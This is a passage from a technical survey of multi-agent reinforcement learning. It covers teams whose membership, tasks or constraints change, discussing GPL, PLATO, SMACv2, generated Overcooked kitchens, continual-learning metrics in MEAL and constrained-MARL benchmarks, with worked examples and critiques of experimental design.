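A joint action lists only the agents present. With agents 1 and 3 present, it might be $\{(1, \text{load}), (3, \text{left})\}$, and after agent 3 leaves, $\{(1, \text{load})\}$. The Open Dec-POMDP also lets the team vary, but it involves finding a policy for every agent. Here the designer controls only the learner, which sees the state and its teammates' past actions but has to infer their types.

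### How GPL values an action

Graph-based policy learning, or GPL, is Rahman and colleagues' method for training the learner. At each step it does four things:

1. It updates a list of numbers for each teammate that summarises how the teammate has behaved. A newcomer starts with zeros, and GPL deletes the list when a teammate leaves.
2. It predicts the probability $q(a^j \mid s)$ that teammate $j$ will take each action.
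3. It estimates how much each agent's action, and each pair of actions, adds to the learner's return.
4. It averages these estimates over the predicted actions and normally picks the learner's action with the highest result.

The prediction step uses a graph neural network, which treats each agent as a node and can process any number of nodes. For the third step, GPL writes the value of a joint action as a sum:

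$$Q(s, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{j} Q^{j}(a^j \mid s) + \sum_{j \neq k} Q^{j,k}(a^j, a^k \mid s).$$

The sum gains terms when an agent joins and loses them when it leaves. The same small networks compute the terms for every agent, so a newcomer needs no extra training. The sum also saves a lot of computation. Five agents with six actions each have $6^5 = 7{,}776$ joint actions, but they form only 10 pairs with 36 combinations of actions each.

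Suppose a level-1 learner and a level-2 partner stand next to a level-3 item. The pair term for both agents loading is 3, which is the learner's reward for the item, and every other term is zero. If GPL predicts that the partner will load with probability 0.8, the value of loading to the learner is $0.8 \cdot 3 = 2.4$. If the partner leaves, the pair term disappears and the value of loading falls to zero.

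If a second agent of level 2 joins them and will load with probability 0.5, adding another pair term of the same size gives $2.4 + 1.5 = 3.9$, more than the item is worth. The true value is $(1 - 0.2 \cdot 0.5) \cdot 3 = 2.7$, because one helper is enough. Training can shrink the pair terms, but no sum of individual and pair terms is right for every combination of these three agents' actions. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that GPL can do worse in games whose values can't be written as such a sum. The error may also grow when the team is larger than any in training.

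### Altered foraging and pursuit games

Rahman and colleagues tested GPL on altered versions of Level-Based Foraging and Wolfpack. In Wolfpack, hunters chase prey that has learned to escape, and at least two hunters must stand next to the prey to catch it. Each hunter in the pack earns two points for every hunter in the pack, but a hunter that approaches the prey alone loses half a point.

| | Foraging | Wolfpack |
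|---|---|---|
| Grid | 8 by 8 | 10 by 10 |
| Longest episode | 50 steps | 200 steps |
| Time a teammate stays | 15 to 25 steps | 25 to 35 steps |
| Time it stays away | 10 to 20 steps | 15 to 25 steps |
| Teammate types in the pool | 9 | 9 |
| Largest team in training | 3 | 3 |
| Largest team in the test | 5 | 5 |

The computer draws each teammate's times at random from these ranges, and returning teammates may have to wait if the team is full. Each time a teammate enters, it also gets a random type from the pool. One foraging type heads for the nearest item it can see, another for the farthest, and a third follows the agent with the highest level. In a preliminary check, agents trained with one type often did badly with others, so the types call for different behaviour.

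Suppose 10 steps remain in the foraging task. A level-1 learner and a level-2 partner stand together, 6 steps from loading a level-3 item. The learner could instead load a level-1 item in the opposite direction in 4 steps. The partner has been present for 15 steps and is still there, so its total stay is equally likely to be any number from 16 to 25 steps. The chance that it stays for the 6 steps they need is therefore 5 in 10. If it leaves, it will be away for at least 10 steps, so it cannot return in time to help.

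| Learner's plan | Expected points |
|---|---|
| Go straight for the small item | 1.0 |
| Go for the large item and keep going if the partner leaves | 1.5 |
| Go for the large item but turn back as soon as the partner leaves | 1.8 |

If the partner leaves halfway, after 3 steps, the learner has 7 steps left and needs all 7 to walk back and load the small item. If it delays by even one step, it loses the point. If the partner leaves after 4 or 5 steps, it is too late to turn back. An agent can therefore choose sensibly at the start and still lose points by reacting slowly, which a test with a fixed team would not reveal.

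### GPL's results

Rahman and colleagues also used FortAttack, a game in which defenders guard a fort and both sides can shoot. The table gives average returns with up to five agents per team:

| Method | Foraging | Wolfpack | FortAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPL, always taking the best-valued action | 2.32 | 36.36 | 14.20 |
| GPL, choosing at random in favour of better actions | 2.40 | 37.61 | 16.82 |
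| Graph network with predicted teammate actions as input | 1.80 | 30.87 | 8.12 |
| Graph network alone | 2.07 | 8.88 | 7.01 |
| Placeholders | 1.41 | 20.57 | −3.51 |
| Placeholders with predicted teammate actions as input | 1.22 | 14.24 | −3.51 |
| MADDPG | 0.91 | 19.20 | −4.83 |
| DGN | 0.64 | 2.18 | −5.98 |

The foraging results are good evidence that placeholders generalise poorly to larger teams. The methods with placeholders did about as well as the graph networks in training, but fell behind when the team-size limit rose to five. In Wolfpack, however, the plain graph network did much worse than placeholders, so accepting any number of agents is not enough by itself. GPL also beat the plain graph network only slightly in foraging, and the margins of error overlap for one of GPL's two versions.

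Rahman and colleagues trained MADDPG and DGN as whole teams, then tested one member of each team with agents from the pool. The low scores of these methods may come more from unfamiliar partners than from changes in team size. The FortAttack comparison also favours GPL because the training settings were chosen to work for GPL. In the other two games, the settings were chosen to suit the basic placeholder method, but this was not possible in FortAttack because that method never learned the game.

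GPL's advantage in FortAttack seems to come partly from better credit assignment. It learned that shooting an attacker within range benefits the defenders, whether the learner or a teammate fires. Because the same network estimates the value of every defender's shots, the learner could discover from its teammates' shots that shooting was useful, while learners using the simpler methods first had to shoot an attacker themselves.

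The test changes the team's size while teammates still join and leave, so its scores combine the effects of both. Testing the same agents in teams of five with fixed membership would show how much of the loss comes from size alone.

*A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Rahman, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) extended GPL to learners that see only part of their environment. One version kept many guesses about the hidden state and was best at identifying which unseen teammates were present. But it earned less reward than a version that compressed the learner's observations into a single summary, because that summary captured the state and the teammates' actions more accurately.

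In *Open Ad Hoc Teamwork with Cooperative Game Theory*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) gave a theoretical basis for GPL's sum of pair terms. In their model, the learner tries to make the team stable, meaning no agent has a reason to leave. They tested the resulting method, CIAO, on Rahman and colleagues' foraging and Wolfpack games. Teammates in these games leave when their time runs out, so a good score can't show that the learner persuaded anyone to stay. *Shapley Machine* (2025) extends the theory to teams in which the designer controls several agents and the numbers of controlled and uncontrolled agents both vary.

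### Measuring misplaced credit

Saleh Abadi and Soh tried to measure how openness affects credit assignment when every agent is learning. Their wildfire task had three robots in fixed positions on a 3-by-3 grid and started with two fires. One version was closed. In the others, robots stopped to refill or repair, fires changed and new ones started, equipment wore out, or all of these happened together.

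Two common algorithms, DQN and MAPPO, trained for 160,000 episodes and were evaluated in 250 runs. DQN learns the value of an agent's actions from later rewards, while MAPPO uses a critic with information about the whole team. Both scored highest in the closed version, where teammates, tasks and equipment stayed fixed, and lowest when all three could change. Changing tasks lowered the reward more than absent robots did, and changing equipment lowered it least. Training with such changes took about 1.2 times as long to settle, and the algorithms' errors fluctuated more.

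Saleh Abadi and Soh attribute these losses to misplaced credit, but the experiment can't establish that. A robot that is refilling cannot fight fires, so even a perfect team would earn less. Random fires and absences also make returns harder to predict, which can produce larger errors even when the algorithm assigns credit correctly. A more direct test would replay an episode from the same state with one robot idle, measure how much the team's return falls, and compare that with the credit the algorithm gave the robot.

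The experiment is also a mild test of a changing team, because refilling robots stayed in the model but could not act.

### PLATO

PLATO, the method of Saleh Abadi and colleagues, does without placeholders. Each robot summarises its team by taking the mean, variance, minimum and maximum of every feature, such as tank level. The summary has the same length for any number of robots. A network turns it into a query $q$, and another turns each fire $x$ into a key $k_x$. The robot then scores every fire against the query:

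$$u_x = \mathbf{v}^{\top}\tanh(\mathbf{W}_K k_x + \mathbf{W}_q q), \qquad \pi(x) = \frac{e^{u_x}}{\sum_y e^{u_y}}.$$

Training determines $\mathbf{v}$, $\mathbf{W}_K$ and $\mathbf{W}_q$. The sum covers the fires now burning and the option of doing nothing, so $\pi(x)$ is the probability of choosing fire $x$. Suppose a robot chooses fire A with probability 0.6, fire B with 0.2 and nothing with 0.2. If fire C breaks out and scores the same as A, the probabilities become 0.375 each for A and C and 0.125 each for B and nothing, so A is still three times as likely as B.

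This design loses some information. If the query stays the same, C can affect the choice between A and B only by changing A's or B's features. The team summary can also omit which robot has which resources. If the features are position and tank level, a robot with a full tank in the north and one with an empty tank in the south give the same summary as the reverse.

Saleh Abadi and colleagues compared PLATO with three learning methods and several simple rules. DICG and DGN learn to coordinate through graphs of agents, and MOHITO was designed for changing tasks. Each episode lasted 100 steps. Putting out a fire of size $s$ earned $2^s$ points, and letting it burn out cost the same amount. These are the average returns on the 4-by-4 grid, which had six robots:

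| Method | Closed | Fires spread | New fires ignite | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLATO | 12.00 | 19.47 | 228.81 | 149.35 |
| DICG | 12.00 | 12.11 | 128.63 | 74.39 |
| DGN | 11.79 | 10.83 | 82.99 | 64.16 |
| MOHITO | 12.00 | 6.11 | 41.97 | 33.91 |
| Always fight the strongest fire | 12.00 | 7.68 | 161.24 | 80.64 |
| Always fight the weakest fire | 12.00 | 10.36 | 137.36 | 49.40 |

PLATO performed best in all three open versions, by a clear margin. The methods scored almost the same in the closed version, so it would have been a poor guide to their performance in the others. When new fires could ignite, the rule of fighting the strongest fire beat all three rival learning methods. PLATO beat that rule by 42% with new fires alone and by 85% with both kinds of change, which is better evidence of its quality than its lead over the other learning methods.

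It is hard to tell how much agents leaving contributed to the results, because no version had departures with a fixed set of fires. In all three open versions, robots had to leave when they ran out of suppressant, but the fires changed too. Absences were also short. In the hardest version, an empty robot had a 60% chance of refilling at each step, so it needed about 1.7 steps on average, while foragers in Rahman and colleagues' test stayed away for at least 10.

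PLATO's results were mixed when the researchers moved trained teams to new grids without further training. Three robots trained on a 3-by-3 grid did significantly better than the rival methods in all three open versions of a 5-by-5 grid. But after training on a 2-by-3 grid, PLATO earned only 13.68 in the hardest version of the 4-by-4 grid, while DICG earned 48.69. Giving PLATO a memory of earlier steps raised its score to 37.97. All of these tests used the same three robots, so they show how PLATO performs with new places and fires but give little evidence about larger teams.

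### Choices, newcomers and unfinished work

In the altered foraging and Wolfpack games, the agents' actions don't affect when a teammate leaves. In FortAttack, a defender leaves when an attacker shoots it, and in the wildfire tasks the robots' own choices affect when they leave. The average return doesn't show whether a team has learned to plan for this, but a tester could find out by recording when robots leave, imposing the same departures at random times, and checking whether the team does worse.

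Newcomers in GPL's main tests come from the same pool of teammate types as in training, so only the size and mix of the team are new. GPL's version for learners with a limited view was also tested with teammates not seen in training. PLATO's tests include no unfamiliar teammates, because the robots share one policy and the same robots return.

These tests also do not reward an agent for remembering a teammate, because the altered games give a returning teammate a new random type. GPL deletes what it has learned about a teammate that leaves, and this does not hurt its performance.

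The handover of unfinished work has been studied even less. When a forager leaves on its way to an item, there is no partly finished work for a teammate to take over. The remaining robots can take over a half-extinguished fire, but they can see its condition for themselves. *One Policy, Many Bodies* (2026) comes closer to testing a handover, with simulated bodies that carry a table together. In one episode, one of five carriers lets go after 6.7 seconds, and the other four carry the table on and put it down. In another, a fourth body joins three carriers and finds a place to grip. The policy was trained only with teams that stayed together for a whole episode, so these changes were new to it, but two episodes can't show how often it would fail.

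The carriers can also see all the information they need. But if a robot searches half a building and leaves without telling the others which rooms are empty, they may have to search those rooms again. None of these tests measures how much of this information the team keeps when a member leaves.

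## Changing the task

A team can also keep all its members and get different work. A warehouse company might move its robots to a building with another floor plan, retrain them every few months as it adds products, or give them an urgent order while they are filling another. Researchers alter benchmarks to imitate each of these cases:

- **New instances:** the team does the same kind of task on a map, layout or starting position it has not met. Its policy stays frozen during the test.
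- **Sequences:** the team trains on one task after another, and the tester checks whether it can still do the earlier ones.
- **Arriving tasks:** new work appears, or the goal changes, during an episode.

A team that has memorised routes through ten buildings can do very well on a test of task sequences and still get lost in an eleventh building.

### StarCraft battles won blind

In SMAC, every battle on a given map begins with the same units in the same places. If the rest of the battle were also deterministic, the agents would not need to observe anything. Each joint action would lead to one known state, so a designer could record the best team's joint actions as a list $\mathbf{a}_0, \mathbf{a}_1, \mathbf{a}_2, \dots$, and a team that replayed the list one timestep at a time would earn the same return. Such a policy is open-loop, while a closed-loop policy responds to what the agents observe.

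*SMACv2* measured how close SMAC comes to this extreme by training "blind" teams, whose units received only their own ID number and the current time step. On at least four maps, blind teams trained with MAPPO did as well as sighted teams. On another, where 27 units face 30, the blind team did much worse than the sighted one but still had a high win rate. *SMACv2* then tried QMIX on the maps that the blind MAPPO teams had not fully solved. Both methods failed on only four of SMAC's 14 maps, including "corridor".

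Blind teams did worse overall, so observations help in SMAC, but on most maps a good win rate is weak evidence that a team uses them. The researchers found further evidence of this when they hid every feature of the battle and predicted QMIX's estimate of future reward from the time step alone. The error was only 5% to 10% of the average estimate for most of an episode.

SMACv2 draws the units and their starting positions at random for each battle. The two armies either start as mirror images on opposite sides, or one starts in the centre with the other around it. SMAC gave every unit type the same sight and attack ranges, but SMACv2 uses the true ranges from StarCraft II, with a minimum attack range of 2. After these changes, blind teams could not learn a good policy on any map. Sighted teams also had trouble, and rarely won when their 20 units faced 23 enemies. In an optional harder mode,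 each enemy stays hidden from every unit except the first to spot it, and teams struggled to reach even modest win rates. Tessera and colleagues separately tested whether a team that has to look also has to remember what it saw.

SMACv2 tests teams on new battles, but draws them from the same distribution as the training battles. Each army has three possible unit types, with the same probabilities in training and testing. A team of five can therefore have only 21 different line-ups, and a long training run will include nearly all of them. Most of the novelty is in the units' positions. SMACv2 tests whether a team can handle a wide range of battles like those it trained on, but does not test whether it can handle a fourth unit type. The software lets researchers define their own distributions, so they could train a team on one mix of units and test it on another.

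### Generated kitchens

Researchers usually train and test Overcooked agents in the same standard kitchens, but several groups have written programs that generate more.

*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) generated 6,000 kitchens of 7 by 5 squares and used a path-finding algorithm to check that the cooks could reach everything. Its training method repeatedly chooses a kitchen and a partner for the agent to practise with. Earlier methods of this kind choose by regret, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. This method chooses the kitchen-partner pairs with the lowest return.

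The two rules can disagree. Suppose the agent earns 120 of a possible 200 points in one kitchen and all 40 of a possible 40 in another. Choosing by regret picks the first kitchen, where the agent can still improve, but choosing by low return picks the second, where it already earns the maximum. In practice, nobody knows the best possible return, so regret is an estimate. In tests by You and colleagues with a simulated human partner, choosing by low return did better in all five unseen kitchens. This rule depends on a generator that excludes impossible kitchens, because a kitchen where nobody can make soup would always score zero and keep being chosen.

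Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024), in *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, left that check out, following common practice in research on generated environments. Their generator places between one and 15 walls and one or two of each kind of object. Agents train only in generated kitchens and then work in the five standard ones, which they have never seen. Here each agent is paired with its own copy:

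| Source of the training kitchens | Average return in the five standard kitchens |
|---|---|
| Random placement | 4.21 |
| Random kitchens, replayed if useful for learning | 0.68 |
| Small edits to earlier kitchens | 0.61 |
| A second network that learns to design kitchens (PAIRED) | 13.12 |
| The five standard kitchens themselves | 216.76 |

A soup is worth 20 points, so even the best of the generated curricula led to less than one soup per episode on average. Agents trained with PAIRED delivered two or more soups in only 14.6% of episodes. The last row shows that the same network can learn all five kitchens at once, so it is large enough for the task. The low scores more likely come from the training kitchens. About a quarter of the random ones were impossible, and many others required long, inefficient walks.

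Ruhdorfer and colleagues also tested the agents in mirrored, rotated and squeezed versions of a simple kitchen. Within each group of versions, the best strategy was the same apart from direction, but returns still varied widely. The agents seem to have learned where to go in particular kitchens more than how to make soup.

With unfamiliar partners in the standard kitchens, the PAIRED agents often did only slightly better than an agent that acts at random. These scores are weak evidence of how well they adapt to partners, because an agent that can't make soup even with a copy of itself is already struggling with the kitchen.

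### Whether varied kitchens help with new partners

A habit such as "always walk clockwise" may suit one kitchen and be useless in the next. Agents that train in many kitchens therefore have less reason to rely on such habits, which might make them easier to work with. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training agents in self-play, with no variety of partners but in a different kitchen each time.

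Jha and colleagues started with a small game in which two agents have to stand on different green squares. Each step costs a point, and a successful pair gets 3 points per step. A perfect pair needs three steps to reach the squares and then gains a net 2 points on each of the remaining 97, for a total of $-3 + 97 \cdot 2 = 191$, or 0.955 after dividing by 200. Agents that had trained with random starting points and goals, but never with this arrangement, scored 0.931 with partners from other training runs. Self-play agents that had trained on this arrangement did much worse.

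A harder version had a second pair of goal squares, so there were four equally good ways to succeed. The agents from varied training then scored only 0.404 with new partners, though this was still better than fictitious co-play (0.251) and ordinary self-play (0.083). Moving the squares around can stop agents from memorising "go up", but it doesn't determine which of several equally good options two new partners should choose.

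In Overcooked, agents trained for 3 billion steps with each method. Those trained in varied kitchens averaged 130.51 points in the five standard kitchens with partners from other runs. They outscored agents trained in those five kitchens with fictitious co-play or with E3T, which makes the training partner partly random. In 100 newly generated kitchens, the agents trained with fictitious co-play and E3T scored zero. Jha and colleagues also paired agents trained with different methods, and their analysis of those scores again favoured varied training.

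Eighty people then played with the agents, half in Counter Circuit and half in Coordination Ring. The agents trained in varied kitchens scored higher than those trained with fictitious co-play but lower than E3T, which had the advantage of training in the kitchen where it was tested. People rated the agents trained in varied kitchens as better partners than E3T and bumped into them less often.

Training in varied kitchens improved play with new partners, but the floor plans of those kitchens varied little. The generator can produce about $1.16 \times 10^{17}$ kitchens, all based on the walls of the five standard ones. It moves the objects and the cooks, and sometimes rotates the result. It rejects a kitchen if the objects are in the same places as in one of the test kitchens, but the floor plan can be identical. When Ruhdorfer and colleagues retrained these agents and put them in 32 kitchens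 with other floor plans, the average return was 0.46. Agents trained with PAIRED averaged 19.9 in a similar test, or about one soup. Ruhdorfer and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, and differences in setup may explain part of the drop. Still, the benefit that Jha and colleagues found seems to depend on floor plans the agents have trained on.

It is less clear whether training should also vary partners. When Jha and colleagues combined varied kitchens with E3T's partly random partners, the score in the standard kitchens fell from 130.51 to 28.21. They think the combination needs larger networks and longer training. *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* (2025) reports better results from choosing partners and kitchens together, with partners near the limit of what the agent can currently handle. This method outperformed the baselines on the Overcooked Generalisation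 Challenge and scored higher than all of them when paired with human players. Selecting partners by difficulty may therefore work better than making them partly random, but the two studies also differ in other ways.

### New teammates and new layouts together

Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents that should be able to adapt during the test in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*. The agent's network reads a record of what has happened so far, including earlier episodes with the same teammate, and can change its behaviour without changing its weights. One method, Algorithm Distillation, learns from records of other agents improving from beginner to expert. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns to predict an expert's next action from such records. AMAGO-Offline uses the same data but trains to maximise return.

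The training data came from games with 80 teammates that had learned by reinforcement learning. The test teammates followed hand-written rules, so they were held out and also came from a different source. One track of the benchmark uses familiar layouts, while the other changes the layout as well. These are the average returns:

| Method | New teammates, familiar layouts | New teammates, new layouts |
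|---|---|---|
| Algorithm Distillation | 8.1 | 2.6 |
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| AMAGO-Offline | 8.3 | 3.4 |
| Random actions | 7.4 | 8.0 |

None of the methods did much better than random actions on familiar layouts, and all three did worse on new ones. Their returns didn't rise over 100 episodes with the same teammate, so there was little sign of adaptation. Larger networks helped only a little, and access to the teammate's actions gave inconsistent results.

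Random actions score so well because some teammates do all the work. The most capable family of test teammates earned about 40 points on most familiar layouts, whatever the other cook did. With the least capable family, scores were almost always zero or negative. A negative score means penalties for wrong deliveries outweighed rewards for correct ones. On one layout, Algorithm Distillation averaged −18.0 with these teammates and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer averaged −23.4, so an agent that stood still would have done better than either. The zeros are harder to interpret because the comparison doesn't include a best response to each teammate.

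The two tracks also don't isolate the effect of a new layout. The second track changes both the teammate and the layout, and it uses different kitchens from the first. Its agents trained on a single layout and moved to a related one, for example from "cramped up" to "cramped down", so they had no chance to learn what different kitchens have in common. A cleaner test would train agents on many layouts and then try all four combinations of old and new teammates with old and new layouts.

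### Measuring forgetting and transfer

A team that trains on one task after another can lose its earlier skills, because training on a new task changes the weights that produce its behaviour in the old ones. Research on this problem is called continual learning. *MEAL* (Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2026) studies it with cooks who train in one generated kitchen after another and cannot return to earlier ones to practise.

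Their basic score is the number of soups the team delivers, divided by an estimate of how many a single perfect cook could deliver in that kitchen. A score above 1 therefore means that the team did better than one cook could alone. Write $s_i(t)$ for the score in kitchen $i$ at time $t$, $N$ for the number of kitchens and $T$ for the end of all training. The average final score is

$$\mathcal{S} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i(T).$$

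To measure forgetting, let $\tau_i$ be the time when training in kitchen $i$ ends and $p_i$ the score at that moment. The relative drop at a later time is

$$d_i(t) = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{s_i(t)}{p_i}\right).$$

The forgetting score for one kitchen is a weighted average of the drops at all later tests:

$$F_i = \frac{\sum_t w_i(t)\,d_i(t)}{\sum_t w_i(t)}, \qquad w_i(t) = \exp\left(-\lambda\,\frac{t-\tau_i}{T-\tau_i}\right).$$

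The overall forgetting score is the plain average of $F_i$ over every kitchen except the last.

The weights make early losses count more than late ones, and $\lambda$ sets how much more. If a team scores 1.5 when it leaves a kitchen and 0.6 at every later test, its drop is always $0.9/1.5 = 0.6$, so its forgetting score for that kitchen is 0.6. A team that never learned much has little to forget, so a low forgetting score is a good sign only if the team's average score is high.

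Forward transfer is whether earlier tasks help with a new one. Let $A_i$ be the team's average score during its training in kitchen $i$ and $A_i^{b}$ the average score of a team that trains there from scratch. Then

$$\mathcal{FT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{A_i - A_i^{b}}{1 - A_i^{b}}.$$

If the new team averages 0.5 and the experienced one 0.6, transfer is $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$. The formula requires a maximum score of 1, as with a success rate, but scores in these kitchens can exceed 1. If the new team averaged 1.2 and the experienced team 1.4, the formula would give $0.2/(-0.2) = -1$, indicating a loss even though the experienced team did better. The best method's final score in the easiest kitchens was 1.75, so this could have affected some of the published transfer scores. The average and forgetting scores don't have this problem.

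### Longer sequences, larger teams and changing partners

Most earlier benchmarks for continual learning had between 5 and 15 tasks. Tomilin and colleagues made training fast enough for 100 and found that the longer sequence changed the result. They compared two versions of elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method that penalises changes to the weights that mattered most in earlier tasks:

| Method | Average score after 10 kitchens | After 100 kitchens |
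|---|---|---|
| EWC | 1.60 | 0.23 |
| Online EWC | 1.55 | 1.45 |

After 10 kitchens, ordinary EWC and online EWC are too close to separate, so a tester who stopped there would have no reason to prefer online EWC. After 100, ordinary EWC has failed because it adds up the penalties from every kitchen. Suppose each kitchen adds 1 to a weight's importance. After 100 kitchens, the total is 100 and the weight can hardly change. Online EWC reduces the importance carried over from earlier kitchens. If it keeps 90% of the previous total before each addition, the total can never exceed 10, so the network can still learn.

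With Online EWC, Tomilin and colleagues also varied the number of cooks:

| Cooks | Score, small kitchens | Forgetting, small kitchens | Score, medium kitchens | Forgetting, medium kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 1.61 | 0.03 | 1.34 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 1.49 | 0.21 | 1.43 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1.27 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.27 | 1.03 | 0.69 |

The table supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that continual learning becomes harder with every added agent. Two cooks forgot less than one, and in the medium kitchens five forgot less than four. Lower scores in large teams could also come from crowding, since the small kitchens are only six or seven squares wide, including the outer walls. Forgetting is better evidence because it compares each team with its own earlier score. In the medium kitchens, it was far higher with four or five cooks than with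 three.

In another experiment, one agent trained in the same kitchen with eight partners in turn, including one that never moved, one that only handled onions and several trained to be incompatible with one another. An agent with no protection against forgetting lost much of its earlier skill whenever the partner changed. Online EWC preserved far more, especially in Coordination Ring. Unlike the altered foraging games, in which teammates come and go, this test rewards an agent for remembering how to work with a former partner.

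The agents had help that a real team might not get. In the main experiments, the network has a separate set of outputs for each kitchen, and the tester tells it which kitchen it is in. When Tomilin and colleagues removed the separate outputs, performance fell to about a third. The test also uses only the kitchens in which the team trained, so a team could score well by storing 100 separate solutions and picking the right one by number, even if it couldn't cook in a new kitchen.

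### Formations of different sizes

Marzi, Hendawy and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, change the relations between agents in a benchmark called GRAFO. Its agents have to move into a formation that a graph describes, with a node for each agent and links between them. All the agents know the target position of one of them and have to work out the others from the graph. GRAFO has three kinds of sequence:

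- In a **topology switch**, both the agents and the links can change between tasks. The tested sequence has six tasks with three to seven agents.
- In a **connectivity switch**, the same six agents get different links in each of five tasks.
- In a **graph features switch**, four agents keep the same links through four tasks, but other properties of the graph change, such as the distances between linked agents.

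Marzi and colleagues used a graph neural network, which accepts any number of agents. A team trained on a three-agent formation solved that task every time but never solved a five-agent one. A team trained on the five-agent formation solved the three-agent one 1.6% of the time. When a team learned one formation and then the other, it completely forgot the first, in either order. As in Wolfpack, accepting any number of agents was not enough by itself. But each team in the transfer tests had trained on only one formation, so it had never seen how a change in the graph changes the targets. Training on many graphs might improve the result.

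Once the team has learned the first task, the proposed remedy freezes the part of the network that processes the graph and keeps training only the part that chooses actions. Combined with standard methods against forgetting, this averaged 69% success over the six tasks of the topology switch. Freezing the same part before any training gave 38%, so performance depends on what the network learns in the first task, and therefore on the order of tasks. When the sequence began with three agents and grew, teams using two of the standard methods had more trouble learning the later formations.

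### Tasks that arrive during the work

In all of these sequences, one task ends before the next begins. But in the wildfire games, a new fire can break out while every robot is busy, so a robot has to decide whether to leave a half-extinguished fire for the new one. Similarly, a ride-sharing driver may have to respond to a new passenger while on the way to another.

Overcooked has a milder version. Jing and colleagues use a setting from *OvercookedV2* (2025) in which the recipe changes after each correct delivery. The cook who delivers the soup has just finished a job, but the other may already be carrying ingredients for the old recipe. Each cook sees only a 5-by-5 area, so one may also know more about the new order than the other.

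The published returns do not show how well agents handle a recipe change, because a low score could come from following an outdated recipe, working with an unfamiliar teammate or cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. A tester could separate these causes by running the same team with a constant recipe, then counting the wrong soups it delivers just after each recipe change in the normal game. Changing the recipe while the soup is still cooking would be a harder test, because both cooks would have unfinished work to reconsider.

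### What stays the same

Each of these benchmarks varies some things and holds others constant:

| Benchmark | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| SMACv2 | Unit types and starting positions | The goal of winning, army sizes within a scenario, three unit types per army and their probabilities |
| Kitchens of You and colleagues | Layout and partner | Onion soup, six actions, two cooks, a 7-by-5 grid |
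| Overcooked Generalisation Challenge | Walls, objects and partners | Onion soup, six actions, two cooks, limits on walls and objects |
| Kitchens of Jha and colleagues | Objects, starting positions and rotation | Onion soup, six actions, two cooks, five floor plans |
| Benchmark of Jing and colleagues | Teammate, layout and recipe | Six actions, two cooks, the teammate's policy throughout a test |
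| MEAL's main experiments | Layout; in separate tests, team size or partner | Onion soup, six actions, kitchens 6 to 11 squares wide and high, known task identity |
| GRAFO | Formation graph, sometimes with team size | The available actions, the rule that turns a graph into targets, known task identity |

Most of the Overcooked tests keep the rules that Carroll and colleagues set in 2019. Agents that passed all of them could make onion soup in many kitchens, but if an oven were added, they would have no experience of what it does or when to use it. None of the seven benchmarks adds an action or a kind of object after training.

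Even without new rules, testers can make better use of the generators by keeping part of the range out of training. In MEAL, for instance, a team could train in kitchens up to nine squares wide and be tested in kitchens 10 or 11 squares wide, where the cooks often have to pass ingredients over a counter because neither can reach everything. A good score there would show that the team can apply what it learned to larger and more divided kitchens, which a test in kitchens from the training range would not show.

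## Changing the constraints

A constraint is a limit that a team has to respect while it earns reward. Even with the same members and task, a team may have to work differently when a constraint changes, for example if the fire service cuts a crew's water budget or a city lowers the speed limit for delivery robots. Many benchmarks include constraints, but few change them after training.

### Reward under a limit

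If $c(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$ is the cost of a step and $d$ is the limit, the team's problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\mathcal{H}-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\mathcal{H}-1} c(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right] \le d.$$

This limit applies to the average cost over many episodes. A team whose cost is 0 in half its episodes and 50 in the other half still meets a limit of 25. Stricter limits include hard constraints, which apply at every step, and chance constraints, which cap the probability of a violation, both listed in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

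Discounting costs also affects how strict a limit is. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) uses the form above, which discounts rewards but not costs. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) discounts both and gives each agent its own costs and limits. Suppose a robot breaks a rule at each of 1,000 steps, with a cost of 1 per step. Its total cost is 1,000 without discounting but only about 100 with $\gamma = 0.99$, so a limit of 25 is much looser with discounting.

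Researchers have studied several kinds of limit:

- **Cost or safety:** *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, has costs for collisions, speeding, rising too high, touching the ground with the wrong limb and leaving the permitted area.
- **Communication:** *Early to Share, Late to Save* (2026) allows each agent a fixed number of messages per episode and tells it how many it has left.
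- **Equipment or energy:** *Capacity-Aware Planning and Scheduling in Budget-Constrained Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) plans robot maintenance with a shared budget and a cap on how many actions can happen at once.

### Adding costs to robot benchmarks

MuJoCo is a physics simulator in which agents learn to move robots. In its multi-agent version, each agent controls some of a single robot's joints. In the "2x3" version of HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, two agents control three joints each. Gu and colleagues turned these tasks into Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo by adding unsafe areas and penalizing crashes into them. They made the same change to Robosuite, where robot arms put a peg into a hole.

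Shmueli and Shperberg use a later version, from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, which assigns a cost of 1 to each step on which the robot exceeds a set speed. The default limit is an average total cost of 25 per episode, so the robot may speed on an average of 2.5% of the 1,000 steps in a HalfCheetah episode.

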